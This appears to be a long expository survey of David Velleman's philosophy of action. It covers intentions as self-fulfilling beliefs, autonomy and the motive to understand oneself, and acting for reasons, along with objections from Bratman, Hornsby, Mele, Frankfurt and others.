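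Two questions about such beliefs are whether people can form them and whether they should. Holton illustrates the first with an imaginary box containing a card whose colour is whatever you believe it to be. It is hard to see how anyone could settle on blue rather than green, since nothing about the card favours either. Tamsin is better placed because her wants can incline her to one belief or the other.

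Fernandes adapts another of Langton's examples to bring out the second question. Carlo has noticed that he always gets what he believes Santa will bring him. His mother, Tamsin, finds out what he expects and buys it. So if he believes he will get a toy bear, his belief will be true, and the same goes for other toys. Yet he doesn't seem justified in simply believing that he will get the bear. Fernandes thinks he would be no more justified if he found out that his mother buys the toys.

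Velleman replies that Tamsin has evidence for her belief for as long as she holds it. As soon as she expects to go to bed, her evidence is that expectation, together with her knowledge that such expectations come true. She also knows in advance that she will not end up with a false belief, unlike James's climber, who is only guessing that confidence will carry him across.

The reviewer in *The Philosophical Review* grants that the belief and its justification arise at the same time, but argues that the belief comes first in the order of explanation, because Tamsin has to form it before it can justify anything. Velleman compares intending with telling a waiter "I'll have the salad", which both predicts what the customer will eat and instructs the waiter to bring it, making the prediction come true. The reviewer thinks the order comes first, and the customer can predict that he will eat the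 salad only because he has ordered it. On this view, Tamsin likewise first decides to go to bed and then believes that she will because she has decided to.

The reviewer goes too far in also arguing that a self-fulfilling belief can't be true because a true belief must depend on the facts, and here the fact depends on the belief. A man who blushes because he fears he will blush was right that he would, even though his fear caused it.

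The objection about evidence is stronger. Rules of evidence protect us from error, but they also require that something favour what we believe over the alternatives, and in Carlo's case nothing favours the bear over the train. Tamsin's wants do favour one action over another, but Velleman can't rest her justification on them as evidence, since he says she may decide against even conclusive evidence about her own motives. He therefore has to say that knowing she can't be wrong is enough to justify her.

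According to Langton, he says that an intention deserves to be called a belief because it represents something as true and because the person gives it up when the evidence turns against it. If Tamsin finds that the reading lamp is broken, for example, she will stop intending to read. But he adds that the label isn't what matters. He could therefore let his critics reserve the word "belief" for states that people form in response to evidence, and the angry man would still retaliate in the same way. But he would then find it harder to maintain, as he did in 1989, that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning.

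### Consistency

One reason to think that intentions are beliefs is that both have to be consistent. A woman who intends to have lunch in Leeds on Tuesday and also intends to have lunch in Cardiff at the same hour has made a mistake. If intentions are beliefs, it is the familiar mistake of believing two things that can't both be true. Holton observes that Bratman, who allows intention without belief, has more trouble explaining the mistake.

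Bratman doubts that the rules for belief can account for everything that rationality demands of intentions. Suppose the woman intends to fly to Lisbon on Friday and knows that she must book a ticket today, but doesn't intend to book one. She seems irrational. If her intention to fly is a belief that she will fly, she ought to believe that she will book. But rationality seems to require her to *intend* to book, and believing that one will do something isn't always intending it. She also knows that if she flies she will miss her sister's phone call. She ought to believe that she will miss it, but nobody thinks she has to intend to miss it.

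The sister's call raises a related problem for Velleman's definition. Fernandes reports Bratman's objection that a belief about a known side effect may fulfil itself and be based on desire without being a decision. The woman expects to miss the call because she wants to fly, and her expectation may help make her miss it.

Kieran Setiya, who also thinks intention is a kind of belief, is among those who try to explain the demand to intend the means as a demand on belief. One way is to add that the woman knows she won't book unless she intends to. If she believes she will fly, she must then believe she intends to book. Bratman answers that this belief might be false. She may think she decided last night to book, when she only thought about it. Her beliefs would be consistent, but she would still lack an intention she needs.

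Velleman can say more than this, because on his account an intention must be a belief that the person takes to be self-fulfilling. The woman's expectation that she will fly to Lisbon can be self-fulfilling only if it leads her to book. Once she sees that she isn't going to book, she can no longer think that expecting to fly will get her there, so she is no longer entitled to expect it. She must either intend to book or stop intending to fly. Her plan doesn't depend on her intending to miss the call, however, because she will miss it without doing anything to bring that about.

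This explains the ordinary case without assuming a separate rule that people must intend the means to their ends. It still leaves Bratman's case of the woman who wrongly thinks she has decided to book. Velleman would have to say that she is mistaken about herself but not irrational, which seems reasonable, since she will book as soon as she discovers the mistake.

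## Autonomy: a motive that does the agent's work

A self-fulfilling expectation could still form and take effect without any help from the person who has it. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, Velleman (1992) gives an example in which even a decision seems to do this. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend makes some offhand remarks, Velleman answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had made his replies sharp.

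The standard account fits this case. His desires caused a decision, and the decision caused the remarks that carried it out. The causal chain did not go wrong, as it did when the bidder's arm flew up in a spasm, and he was not fighting a craving, as the addict was. Yet he may feel that he neither made the decision nor carried it out, and that the remarks came from his resentment rather than from him.

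People also talk like this to excuse themselves, and the friend could fairly answer that the resentment was the man's own. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby agrees with the friend. In *Agency and Alienation* she argues that the desires and emotions behind a person's conduct belong to that person even when he or she regrets them. She contrasts them with the movements in anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury in which a hand moves against its owner's will. Velleman can accept most of this. In his 2004 replies, he writes that what we are willing to count as someone's doing can expand or contract with what is at stake, and the friend has a good deal at stake. The example requires only that this ending differs from one the man had thought over and chosen.

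Answering sharply was something the man did in the full sense, because he knew he was doing it and could have explained that the remarks were provoking. But he had no idea that he was ending the friendship, so it seems best to say that he governed his side of the quarrel but not the ending of the friendship.

### The argument

To find out what was missing, Velleman asks what we suppose an agent contributes when he acts fully. For example, a tired man wants to go to choir rehearsal but has a stronger desire to stay in. If the two desires simply competed, he would stay. But on reflection he decides that tiredness is a poor reason to miss the last practice before a concert, and he gets up. We would say that he sided with the weaker desire and made it win.

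The argument then runs as follows.

1. In full action, a person reviews the motives that incline him to act and adds his own weight to some of them.
2. Whatever does this work in him is what we call the agent.
3. Some mental state must do the work, because a person causes nothing over and above what states and events in him cause. Since the work includes adding force to a desire, the state must be a motive.
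4. It can't be a motive that he could review and disown. If he can step back from a motive and judge it, then he is doing the judging, and the motive is only the thing he judges.
5. The only motive he can never step back from in this way is the one that drives the review itself.

In 1992 Velleman called this motive the desire to act in accordance with reasons, and so to do what makes sense. Going to the rehearsal makes more sense to the singer than staying at home, so this desire adds to his wish to sing, and together they outweigh his tiredness. We can therefore describe how he sided with the weaker desire only in terms of desires and their strengths.

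Hussain (2004), in *The Guise of a Reason*, points out that this is more modest than an ordinary reduction, because Velleman claims only that such a motive *could* do the agent's work. That would be enough to show that agency is compatible with a world in which events cause other events.

The fifth step infers too quickly that a single motive drives every review. Even if each review is driven by some motive, the motive might differ from one review to the next. The singer may be thinking about his evening because he is afraid of the conductor. Tomorrow he may examine this fear because he wants to be less timid, and disown it. A different motive would then drive each review, and he could later step back from any of them.

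Velleman answers in his 2004 replies that mental processes would not be coherent enough to form a point of view unless the drive to understand regulated them. Fear may have started the singer thinking about his evening, but he can't think about it without trying to work something out. On this view, the drive to understand is present in every review, whatever else prompts it.

It is also hard to say what the desire is for. If it is a desire to act for *some* reason, perhaps nobody could lose it and still deliberate. But it wouldn't help the singer choose, since he has a reason to stay and a reason to go. A desire to act for the *best* reason would help him, but people can stop caring about the best reason and still be agents. For example, someone might knowingly settle for the second-best flat because he is sick of looking.

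The later wording, in terms of intelligibility, partly solves this problem, because someone who wants to understand himself will usually prefer to understand himself better. So a single desire might both keep the singer thinking and favour the option that makes more sense. That desire still wouldn't help him choose if both evenings made perfectly good sense to him and he wanted no more than that.

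### Frankfurt's regress

The requirement that the motive be one nobody could disown comes from a debate about Harry Frankfurt's work. In 1971 Frankfurt compared two addicts who both take a drug because they crave it. One is happy with his addiction, while the other hates it and struggles against it. Frankfurt explained the difference by their second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. The willing addict wants his craving to move him, so he identifies with it. The unwilling addict wants it not to move him, and when it does, he is alienated from what he does.

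Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire. Suppose a woman wants to be moved by ambition. She realises that she wants this only because her school taught her to despise contentment, and she wishes it had not. She is now alienated from her second-order desire. To say where she really stands, Frankfurt would need a third-order desire, but she could be alienated from that one too. Stopping at the highest desire she has would be arbitrary, because it may be only the last one she thought of.

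Watson proposed that we look to a person's values instead. Velleman replies that people can be alienated from their values too. A man whose parents taught him that rest is sinful may still believe it and wish the belief didn't influence him. Treating identification as something a person simply does, with no further explanation possible, would bring back the special kind of causation by persons that Velleman wants to avoid.

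"Identification and Identity", an essay in Velleman's *Self to Self*, discusses Frankfurt's later view that a person acts autonomously when his choices come from the essential character of his will. Some acts are unthinkable for the person, and he cannot help endorsing his inability to do them. Frankfurt's example is Agamemnon, who has to sacrifice either his daughter or the army he commands and loves both. Whichever he sacrifices, he betrays himself, and Frankfurt thinks that, in a sense, the man he was no longer exists.

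Velleman notes that the regress threatens to return here, because the person presumably has to endorse his inability to change his will, and so on. He also thinks Frankfurt is describing authenticity, not autonomy. As evidence, he cites the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott's description of a type of patient who laughs at what he thinks he is supposed to find funny and shows concern when he thinks others expect it. Little of what this patient does comes from his deepest concerns, but he doesn't lack control over his behaviour and, if anything, controls it too tightly.

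Velleman tries to stop the regress by looking for the motive that is at work whenever a person endorses or rejects anything. Frankfurt looked for motives that the person endorses, so one could always ask whether the person endorsed the endorsement. If a person endorsed the motive Velleman describes, that same motive would be driving the endorsement, so the endorsement would add nothing to the person's part in what he does.

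Frankfurt objects to Kant that if the self that governs a person is pure practical reason, it is the same in everyone, and its commands are "issued by no one in particular". The objection also applies to this proposal, because the wish to make sense of oneself is just as impersonal. Velleman can reply that the singer's wish works on his own desires, memories and idea of himself, so it will favour different actions from his neighbour's. Agamemnon might still say that his daughter is closer to him than any wish to be intelligible. That may be true, but if the case of Winnicott's patient is sound, what is closest to a person need not govern him.

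### Disowning the wish to understand

Velleman's argument fails if a person can disown the motive, and at first that seems easy. Suppose a woman decides that she has spent her life doing only what she could explain. She envies friends who act on whims, and would like to be rid of the wish to make sense to herself. She seems to have reviewed this motive as she would any other.

Velleman compares the woman's position to looking in a mirror at the point between one's own eyes. A person sees that point in the glass, but he is also looking from it. Similarly, the woman can think about her wish to understand, but she relies on that wish to do so, because she is trying to understand what it has done to her and whether a life without it would be better.

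Velleman accepts in 2004 that a person who cannot withdraw from the drive towards self-understanding need not approve of it, and may go on disliking it. He reached this position by correcting his earlier suggestion that the aim of self-understanding might belong to some system inside the person and not to the person himself. In response to Hussain's criticism, he saw that the person could then view the aim from outside, as someone might deplore the way his nose swells near cats or his palms sweat among strangers. He now says that the inclination "is the agent, functionally speaking", because the behaviour it guides is the person's own doing.

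If a person can disapprove of the wish to understand and it is still "him", then disapproval can't be what makes the unwilling addict's craving foreign to him. Velleman has to say that the craving is foreign because it moves the addict whatever he concludes when he reviews it. This fits the broken friendship, where the man couldn't approve or disapprove of his resolve because he didn't know about it.

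Velleman also can't say that a motive is the agent just because nobody can escape it. A man with severe depression may be unable to escape his gloom because it colours all his thoughts, including his thoughts about the gloom, but few people would say that the gloom is him. Velleman has a good answer, which is that the man couldn't think at all without some drive to understand, whereas he would think more clearly without the gloom.

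But the answer is stronger for thinking than for acting. The woman who envies her friends has to want to understand things in order to reflect on her life. It doesn't follow that this wish has to influence what she does on Saturday. She might stay as curious as ever and resolve not to let her curiosity affect how she spends the weekend. Velleman could reply that she would then have a plan, to act on whims, and that following it would make sense to her. This explains why she sets out on Saturday with no purpose, but it may not explain why she buys a trombone.

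### A motive is not a person

Hornsby thinks that no motive could play the agent's role, as Velleman wants one to, because it is human beings who act, not the states inside them. She says that such a state brings "too little too late". It is too little because an agent is a whole human being, and too late because she was already involved in what led up to the action, since the desires and beliefs were hers.

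Hornsby illustrates the problem with a woman called Jane, who learns everything about the nerve impulses that make an arm go up, from an account that never mentions the creature in which they occur. Jane can understand how the arm comes to move, but she can't find anyone in the account who is raising it, and telling her about one more impulse would not help. Hornsby thinks that someone raises her arm intentionally when she tries to raise it and, in trying, exercises her capacity to raise it, so that the arm goes up because she tries. She admits that this is circular, since it explains raising an arm by a capacity to raise an arm, but she doesn't think we need an explanation that leaves the person out.

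Hornsby also asks how the standard account could be adequate for addicts and people in the grip of resentment, as Velleman allows, but inadequate for everyone else. If the account leaves out the person who acts, it leaves out the addict too, even though an addict who goes to a dealer is also a person acting.

This gives Velleman a good reason to drop his more dramatic complaint, that nobody does anything in the standard account. He only needs to object that the account doesn't distinguish behaviour a person governs from behaviour he doesn't.

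Hornsby also answers the complaint about governing. She thinks agency comes in degrees, depending on self-control, use of reason, wholeheartedness and many other things. She describes a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper before catching her bus. The woman doesn't deliberate much or express any deep values, but nothing is wrong with her agency. Hornsby sees no single state whose presence separates the defective cases from the rest.

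Velleman can say that the wish to understand still guides the woman in the background even here, because she would stop what she was doing if she found herself at the wrong bus stop with no idea why. He also needs a sharp line less than Hornsby supposes. In the 2004 replies he writes that paradigm cases fix what counts as an action, and that particular instances resemble them more or less closely. So both philosophers allow for degrees. They disagree about whether one thing explains the paradigm, as Velleman thinks, or the paradigm is a collection of abilities that often go together.

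Hussain raises a related worry. On a demanding view of agency, a person is aware of a principle and guides himself by it, as a driver does when she keeps to the speed limit because she knows what it is. Hussain finds it hard to see how a motive could provide this kind of guidance, because it seems to be only a causal mechanism leading from what someone believes about his desires to what he does. This makes it more like a device that prevents a van's engine from exceeding the limit.

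The comparison is not quite fair to Velleman, because his mechanism works through what the person understands about himself, while the van would slow down whatever its driver understood. If Hussain wants something in the person that consults the principle and then applies it, he seems to be asking for a smaller agent inside the agent, and the same question would arise about that agent. But he is right that a motive could push someone towards an action without justifying it, so Velleman still has to explain how considerations gain the authority of reasons.

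### Completing the standard account

Alfred Mele agrees with some of Hornsby's criticisms but keeps the standard account. According to Hornsby, Mele denies that any single state of mind corresponds to Velleman's highest grade of agency, and he thinks that some of the difficulty in locating the agent disappears once we accept that an agent is a human being who acts. If he is right, philosophers may be able to handle Velleman's cases by adding conditions to the standard account rather than a new motive.

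Mele's 2004 article on Velleman suggests what such conditions might be. He imagines a philosopher, Velma, who holds that decisions aim at making up one's mind on the basis of relevant states of mind from which one is not alienated, and without certain Freudian processes being involved. Velma's formula would exclude the cases of the unwilling addict and the broken friendship, and it makes no reference to understanding oneself.

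Velleman replies that the formula is circular, because making up one's mind already *is* deciding, and a decision can't be defined as something that aims to be a decision. He adds that using the word "relevant" means assuming what a theory of reasons should explain. His third complaint, the most important for autonomy, is that Mele does not justify the clauses that exclude alienated states and Freudian processes. Similarly, defining health as the absence of every disease on a list might sort patients correctly, but it would not explain what the diseases have in common.

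A defender of the standard account can answer that Velleman needs extra clauses too. Suppose that during the quarrel the man had told himself he was ending the friendship out of honesty, because they no longer had anything in common. He would then have known that he was ending it, and the explanation would have satisfied him, although resentment had led him to it and was still shaping what he said. His wish to understand himself would have supported what he did. Yet it would be just as natural to say afterwards that his resentment had been speaking. Velleman must either add a condition about where the explanation came from or accept that the man governed his behaviour while being wrong about it. The second option is not absurd, since people often act deliberately on mistaken beliefs, but it weakens the original example.

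The problem of autonomy gives only modest support to the motive on its own, because a longer list of conditions might handle the same cases. Velleman replies that the problem should not be considered on its own, and he complains that Mele doesn't address his arguments about reasons, the open future and the other things the motive is meant to explain. A list of conditions written to exclude addicts and people acting on hidden grudges would explain none of those things.

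### Plans and policies

Michael Bratman's alternative relies on plans, which people plainly have. Ally calls plans the cornerstone of Bratman's account of intention, and Bratman extends that account to autonomy through policies about which desires to treat as reasons. The singer might have a policy of not treating tiredness as a reason to skip rehearsal, and the unwilling addict might have a policy of giving his craving no weight. In a footnote to "Identification and Identity", Velleman calls Bratman's work on this subject a promising alternative to Frankfurt's view.

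On Bratman's view, a policy expresses where a person stands because it organises his life over time. The singer practises at home in March and keeps his Thursdays free in April because he will be singing in June. Bratman stops the regress by requiring only that the person be satisfied with the policy, not that he endorse it with a further policy. Being satisfied with it roughly means that none of his other policies conflicts with it.

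Velleman's argument suggests an objection to Bratman, since a person can review and disown a policy. Suppose that for twenty years a man has followed his father's rule of never apologising, and has had no policy that conflicts with it. Then he comes to see it as his father's rule and not his own. If the policy played the role of the agent, it is hard to say who has now stepped back from it. Bratman can answer that the policy expressed where the man stood until he reconsidered it, and that it didn't need to be permanent to do so.

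Bratman and Velleman seem to be answering different questions. One is where the man stood on apologising. We can learn that from his policy, but not from his wish to understand himself, which is neutral about whether to apologise. The other is what was active in him when he reconsidered. That can't be the policy he was reconsidering, but it might be his wish to understand himself. Bratman could say that the man's other plans and policies led him to reconsider. To rule this out, Velleman would have to show that nobody can reconsider anything without wanting to understand it.

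The accounts can also be combined. If the singer has a policy of never missing a Thursday, going out will make more sense to him than staying in, however tired he is. The policy would settle what he does, and his wish to make sense to himself would help motivate him to do it.

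## Acting for reasons

The tired singer has a reason to go to rehearsal, because it is the last one before the concert. He also wants the concert to go well. In his 1996 article, Velleman asks how reasons are related to such wants. Would the singer still have a reason to go if he didn't care about the concert or anything else that rehearsing might bring him?

Philosophers usually discuss this using Bernard Williams's distinction between internal and external reasons. Someone has an internal reason only because of what he already wants or is disposed to want, while an external reason applies to him whatever he wants. If all reasons are internal, a man who cares about nobody else may have no reason to keep a promise, and it would be unfair to accuse him of ignoring one.

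The argument that all reasons are internal has two premises:

1. A reason for someone to do something must be able to sway him towards doing it, if he considers it rationally.
2. The only considerations that can sway him are those that present the action as a way of getting something he wants, or would want once he knew he could get it.

The last clause covers Stephen Darwall's example of someone who doesn't want apple pie until he smells one. Together, the premises seem to imply that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it appeals to his inclinations. This is roughly what David Hume meant by calling reason the slave of the passions.

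Many philosophers who believe in external reasons also accept the first premise. Robertson explains that it is appealing because, if a reason really favours a person's doing something, he must be able to act in the light of it. Robertson also says the premise has come under increasing attack. Velleman needs it to argue that reasons depend on a motive, since they would have to depend on one only if they had to be able to move someone.

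Christine Korsgaard found a gap in the argument. Suppose the singer learns that if he stays at home, a nervous friend will have to sing his solo, and this doesn't move him. The first premise implies only that *either* he has no reason to go *or* he isn't considering the matter rationally. Perhaps concern for one's friends is part of being rational. If so, the friend's predicament is a reason for him to go, and his indifference is a fault in him.

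Anyone who takes this view has to say what a rational person cares about and justify the list. Korsgaard accepts this burden and objects that Williams just assumes nobody can meet it. Velleman agrees with her about Williams but expects the justification to be "awfully hard" to find. He therefore looks for reasons that don't vary with people's wants, without having to say what people ought to want.

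### A game whose only object is winning

Someone might try to escape the burden by saying that a rational person need only want to do the right thing, or whatever reasons support. It would be hard to deny that rational people want this.

Velleman answers this proposal by distinguishing between formal and substantive objects. A wish to do the right thing gives a person nothing to aim at until something makes an action right, just as a game whose only object is winning gives its players nothing to aim at.

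Other ways of stating the aim fail for similar reasons. If practical reasoning aims to work out what to do, and this means arriving at some action or other, tossing a coin would always succeed. If it means arriving at the correct action, we still need to know what makes an action correct. "The best thing to do" may likewise mean only whatever action the reasoning is meant to find. If it instead means the action that does most for people's welfare, the singer has something to look for, but we then have to justify the claim that he ought to care about welfare.

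Velleman argues that "reason" and "rational" can't supply the missing aim either. To justify an action is to show that it meets a standard of correctness, so nothing can justify an action until there is such a standard. A rational action is one that competent practical reasoning would produce, and reasoning is competent if it tends to succeed, so we still need to know what counts as success. In a footnote he leaves room for a Kantian exception. The bare concept of a reason might rule out considerations that could not be reasons without contradiction, just as one could hunt anything except what could not possibly be a quarry.

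The argument makes a good case that practical reasoning needs some definite standard, but not that it needs only one. A person might consider his own welfare, his duties and his friends when he deliberates, without having a single measure that covers them all. Velleman supposes that there is a single kind of reason, and supports the idea by pointing to what it would explain.

### The analogy with belief

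Velleman models his account of acting for reasons on belief. A woman can believe that it is raining, assume it for the sake of argument, or imagine it in a daydream. In each case she treats "it is raining" as true in some way. He argues that the three differ in the aim with which she does so. She assumes it to explore a possibility and imagines it for amusement. She believes it only if she or her cognitive faculties are aiming at the truth.

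On this view, truth is the constitutive aim of belief. It is also substantive, because one can say what it is for rain to be falling without mentioning success in reasoning. Wet pavements are a reason to believe that it is raining because they indicate that the belief is true.

Evidence can give someone a reason to believe something he does not want to believe. A man might dread hearing that he is ill and prefer to believe he is well, whatever the facts. His test results are still a reason for him to believe he is ill. As long as he is forming a belief about his health, something in him is responding to evidence, even if he wishes it would stop. If nothing in him were trying to get the answer right, he would be fantasising, and evidence would not bear on what he was doing.

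Reasons for belief are like internal reasons because they apply only to someone with a certain inclination, but they are also like external reasons because every believer has that inclination, whatever else he wants. Velleman concludes that the choice between internal and external is a false choice for reasons for belief, and he hopes to show the same for reasons for action.

The psychologist James Friedrich's work on hypothesis testing suggests that people try to avoid harmful errors. Alfred Mele suggests that if this is right, truth may not be the aim of belief, which raises a doubt about the model. In the 2004 replies, Velleman answers that biased beliefs usually still respond to signs of the truth. A nervous walker may be too quick to take a stick for a snake, but he will change his mind when he prods it. That seems enough for the analogy, which requires only that something regulate belief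 for truth, even if other things interfere.

Chess is an example closer to action. Whether someone has a reason to sacrifice a pawn depends on his playing chess, and so on his trying to win, but not on whether he is bold or cautious. Velleman considers a man who wants to lose to a sensitive eight-year-old. The man still has to pursue checkmate, however feebly, because if he moved the pieces at random the child could complain that he wasn't playing any more. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, describes such a man as playing a more complex version of chess, in which a further aim modifies the aim of checkmate.

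Katsafanas holds that a type of activity constitutively aims at a goal if every instance of it aims at that goal, and if aiming at the goal is part of what makes something an instance. He connects aims to reasons with a principle he calls Success: if an activity aims at a goal, the goal is a standard of success for it and generates reasons for action. He regards this principle as fairly minimal. It is harmless in chess, since anyone who doesn't like the reasons can stop playing. It is more demanding when the activity is action itself, which is why so much depends on whether an agent could lack the aim.

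### The aim of action

Robbing shops, taking naps and brushing teeth have no obvious aim in common. To find one, Velleman compares two ways of catching a glass. In the first, a child knocks it off the table and your hand shoots out before you realise what is happening. In the second, a child picks up a glass and tells you to catch it, and you do. Your hand makes much the same movement for the same purpose both times, but only the second catch is a full action, so having a purpose isn't enough to make a movement one.

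Velleman thinks the second catch has a further aim, which he called autonomy in 1996: to be in conscious control of what you are doing. He compares an action to a company's activity, which consists of work and the management of that work. Reaching for the glass is the work, and consciously directing the reach is the management.

This control depends on the kind of self-fulfilling expectation he identifies with intention. Your inclination towards conscious control holds your hand back until you expect to catch the glass, and then adds to your desire to save it. Autonomy in the 1996 article is therefore close to self-understanding in the other works, at least if knowing what you are doing includes knowing that you are doing it to save the glass.

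Katsafanas reconstructs another route to the same aim, which starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's view of intentional action:

1. Someone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it, without having to observe herself.
2. The best explanation is that she wants to know what she is doing, and satisfies this desire by forming expectations that make themselves true.
3. This desire is therefore among the causes of every action, and its being there is part of what makes something an action.
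4. So action constitutively aims at knowledge of what one is doing.
5. By Success, agents have reason to do what promotes this knowledge.

Someone who thinks that we know what we are doing simply because we have decided to do it will reject the second step. The third step also claims more than the second supports. Even if the desire were among the causes of every action, it might not be part of what makes them actions. Oxygen is among the causes of everything a person does, but we don't conclude that action aims at breathing. The case of the two catches supports the third step better, because there the desire is supposed to distinguish the deliberate catch from the reflex.

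### How a desire enters into a reason

According to the standard account, your reason for catching the glass consists of your desire to save it and your belief that reaching out would do so. Velleman agrees that this desire and belief move your hand, but they also move it when you reach out by reflex, with no chance to reason. He concludes that something else must make you act *for a reason*.

He proposes that the reason is your recognition of the desire, together with your belief about how to satisfy it. When you notice that you want to save the glass and that reaching would save it, reaching becomes something you could knowingly do. This recognition engages your inclination to know what you are doing, rather than making you want to save the glass more. The desire therefore contributes in two ways. It pushes you to reach, and it is a fact about you that would explain your reaching.

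Velleman disavowed the end of the 1996 article, where this proposal appears, but he kept the division of labour in his later work. In his 2000 essay on self psychology, he defines a reason as a rationale in light of which an action makes sense to the agent. Getting something one wants is one such rationale. A reason against an action is a consideration that would make it harder to understand. For example, a man walking into a shoe shop who remembers that he doesn't need shoes may well ask himself what he is doing there.

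Velleman thinks this covers reasons that the standard account handles badly. In 2004 he listed some everyday answers to the question "why?", such as that someone is whistling because he is happy, refuses wine because he doesn't drink, or has arrived already because he is punctual. It is hard to explain these actions as means to an end. The whistler, for example, may not be trying to achieve anything.

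But some items on the list may not be reasons *for* doing something. Velleman points out that Parkinson's disease can be the reason why a man trembles without being a reason for him to tremble. Happiness may likewise be the reason why someone whistles without being a reason for him to whistle. And a punctual man's reason for arriving at nine is usually that the meeting starts at nine, and he might seem a little vain if he came because it was the punctual thing to do.

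The account explains how someone can act for reasons and still fail to do what he thinks he has most reason to do. A consideration can influence him as a reason as long as he sees that it would explain the action, even if he doesn't think of it as a reason. A man may therefore sincerely list the reasons for finishing his tax return and then garden instead, guided by the fine weather and his love of the garden, which he never listed as reasons.

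### The son who considers lying

In Joseph Nuttin's example, a son is tempted to lie about a holiday. On the standard account, his wish to go away with his friends and his belief that a lie would get round his father's objections together give him a reason to lie. If he also wants not to deceive his parents, he has a reason not to.

In Nuttin's account, the son instead has to find out whether he can fit this lie, told in these circumstances, into his image of himself. How far he can adjust that image depends partly on how badly he wants to go and partly on how consistent his personality is. Some people could accept the lie easily, but Nuttin says that those who could not are not "willing" to tell it.

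In Velleman's terms, the son's desire inclines him to lie before he has thought about it. When he thinks about it, he recognises the desire, which partly explains the lie. But he also thinks of himself as honest with his parents, which would make the lie puzzling. He might then reflect that he is nearly eighteen and that his holidays are his own business. If he can see the lie as a step towards running his own life, he has a rationale for it, and his practical reason no longer restrains him.

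Nuttin's remark about bending the image complicates this, because the son might bend it by fooling himself. Perhaps he convinces himself, wrongly, that his father wouldn't mind. That thought makes the lie easier to understand, but in 1996 Velleman counted only true considerations as reasons. Velleman can say that the son acts on something he mistakes for a reason, which the standard account also allows. So a person can satisfy the wish to understand himself without having the reason he thinks he has.

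A more serious difficulty is that the son's reasons depend on his character. A son who lied habitually would find the same lie easy to explain and would have less reason to avoid it. Velleman wanted reasons that don't vary with people's temperaments, and here they seem to vary a great deal. He could compare the two sons to two believers who share the aim of truth but have different evidence. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but while two believers with the same evidence have the same reasons, the evidence that divides the sons is about their own temperaments. On this account, the parents' trust, which many people would consider the main reason not to lie, matters only if it affects what the son can make sense of doing.

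### Is the account circular?

People often say that doing something makes sense when they mean there is good reason to do it. If Velleman meant this, his account of reasons would be circular, and the son would learn nothing from it. Jonathan Dancy objects along these lines that an agent can explain his action only by citing the reasons for it.

Velleman replies that he takes "making sense" from theoretical reasoning, where eclipses and earthquakes make sense if we can explain them. An action likewise makes sense if the person can say what would cause him to do it. Reasons are also causes when people act on them, so the account might still seem circular. To avoid this, he requires a reason to refer to something *else* that moves the agent, and that already influences him before the reason adds any influence of its own.

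For example, the bidder's desire for the clock already disposes her to raise her arm, so a bid makes sense to her before her understanding of it has any effect. The charge of circularity therefore fails if motives can explain behaviour without already counting as reasons, as the reflex catch suggests they can.

The reply conflicts with a hope Velleman expressed at the end of the 1996 article, that considerations which aren't about a person's inclinations might also be reasons. If every reason must cite something that already moves the agent, few such considerations can be reasons. Suppose a woman drops her purse in the street and a stranger calls after her. He would give as his reason that she had dropped it. Velleman has to add some kindness or habit that inclined the stranger to call out, and if he has nothing of the sort, her dropping it gives him no reason to do so. Williams would say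 much the same.

### The guise of the good

An old and still popular view, known as the guise of the good, reverses Velleman's order of explanation. On this view, people act for a reason only if they see something good in what they do, and that apparent good is what makes the action intelligible to them.

Boswell, in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, supports the view with a borrowed example. Someone is spray-painting his left shoe. When a friend asks why, he replies that this will make it weigh a little more than the right one. He isn't making art or preparing for a contest, and he has nothing to add. His answer may be true, but the friend still can't see the point. Boswell infers that an action makes sense to the person doing it only if it seems to them to have some particular kind of value.

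Velleman can partly explain why the friend is baffled. The extra weight is an effect of the painting, and knowing an action's effects isn't the same as being able to explain it. He makes this point against Dancy, who asked why a victim's screams aren't a reason for a torturer to carry on, given that he learns from them what he is doing. But the painter might add that he just wants the left shoe to be heavier. He would then have a motive and a belief that would cause the painting, yet the painting would be hardly less strange. Velleman would have to say that the desire itself is unexplained, because it fits nothing else about the man.

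Kieran Setiya uses a different example against the guise of the good. Someone says that a woman is drinking coffee because she loves Sophocles, and a listener objects that this makes no sense. It doesn't help to add that she *thinks* her love of Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee. Boswell agrees, but answers that she must see a specific good in the coffee. If she believes that drinking it honours Sophocles, we may wonder why she believes this, but we can understand what she is trying to do.

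This answer brings Boswell close to Velleman's argument about games. Both hold that goodness as such is only the formal aim of action, and that a person can't make an action intelligible merely by saying that it meets that aim. But Boswell thinks the person has to cite a particular value, such as honour or winning, while Velleman thinks they can cite whatever would explain the action.

Velleman rejects the view that action aims at the good, on the grounds that people can do what they regard as bad. Milton's Satan says that evil will be his good, but Velleman thinks this means only that evil is what Satan will try to achieve. A defender of the view might answer that Satan wants revenge and sees it as good in one respect. Boswell mentions a view on which anger presents retaliation as payback, which counts as a kind of value. This answer works less well for a man who loses his temper and kicks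 his own car. He can't take revenge on a car, and he knows he will have to pay for the dent. He may still know that he is kicking it because he is furious.

The defender can say that this man doesn't kick the car for a reason, although he can explain the kick. That seems right about many such outbursts. It also shows that Boswell and Velleman use "intelligible" differently. Boswell means that the person sees a point in the action, while Velleman means that the person can explain it. An explanation need not reveal anything good in the action, so Velleman's kind of intelligibility doesn't depend on the guise of the good. But the example also suggests that being able to explain an action may not be enough for having a reason to do it.

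### Intelligible but unsupported

Suppose a spiteful man envies his neighbour's new car and considers scratching it. He knows that he is envious and that scratching the car would be just like him. If he did it, he could easily say what he was doing and why. Most of us would still deny that his spite gives him any reason to do it.

Setiya and Nadeem Hussain have both asked, more generally, whether Velleman explains why considerations *justify* actions or only why they move people. Hussain argues that someone could see that a consideration would explain an action and still wonder whether he ought to do it. Velleman denies that this question is open to anyone who is deciding what to do, because he holds that nobody decides anything without the motive, including whether to go on being an agent.

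Even if nobody can deliberate without this motive, it follows only that the envious man can't help being drawn to what he understands. He may still be wrong to be drawn to it. Velleman sees this difficulty and asks what gives the drive to understand "rational authority as opposed to brute motivational force".

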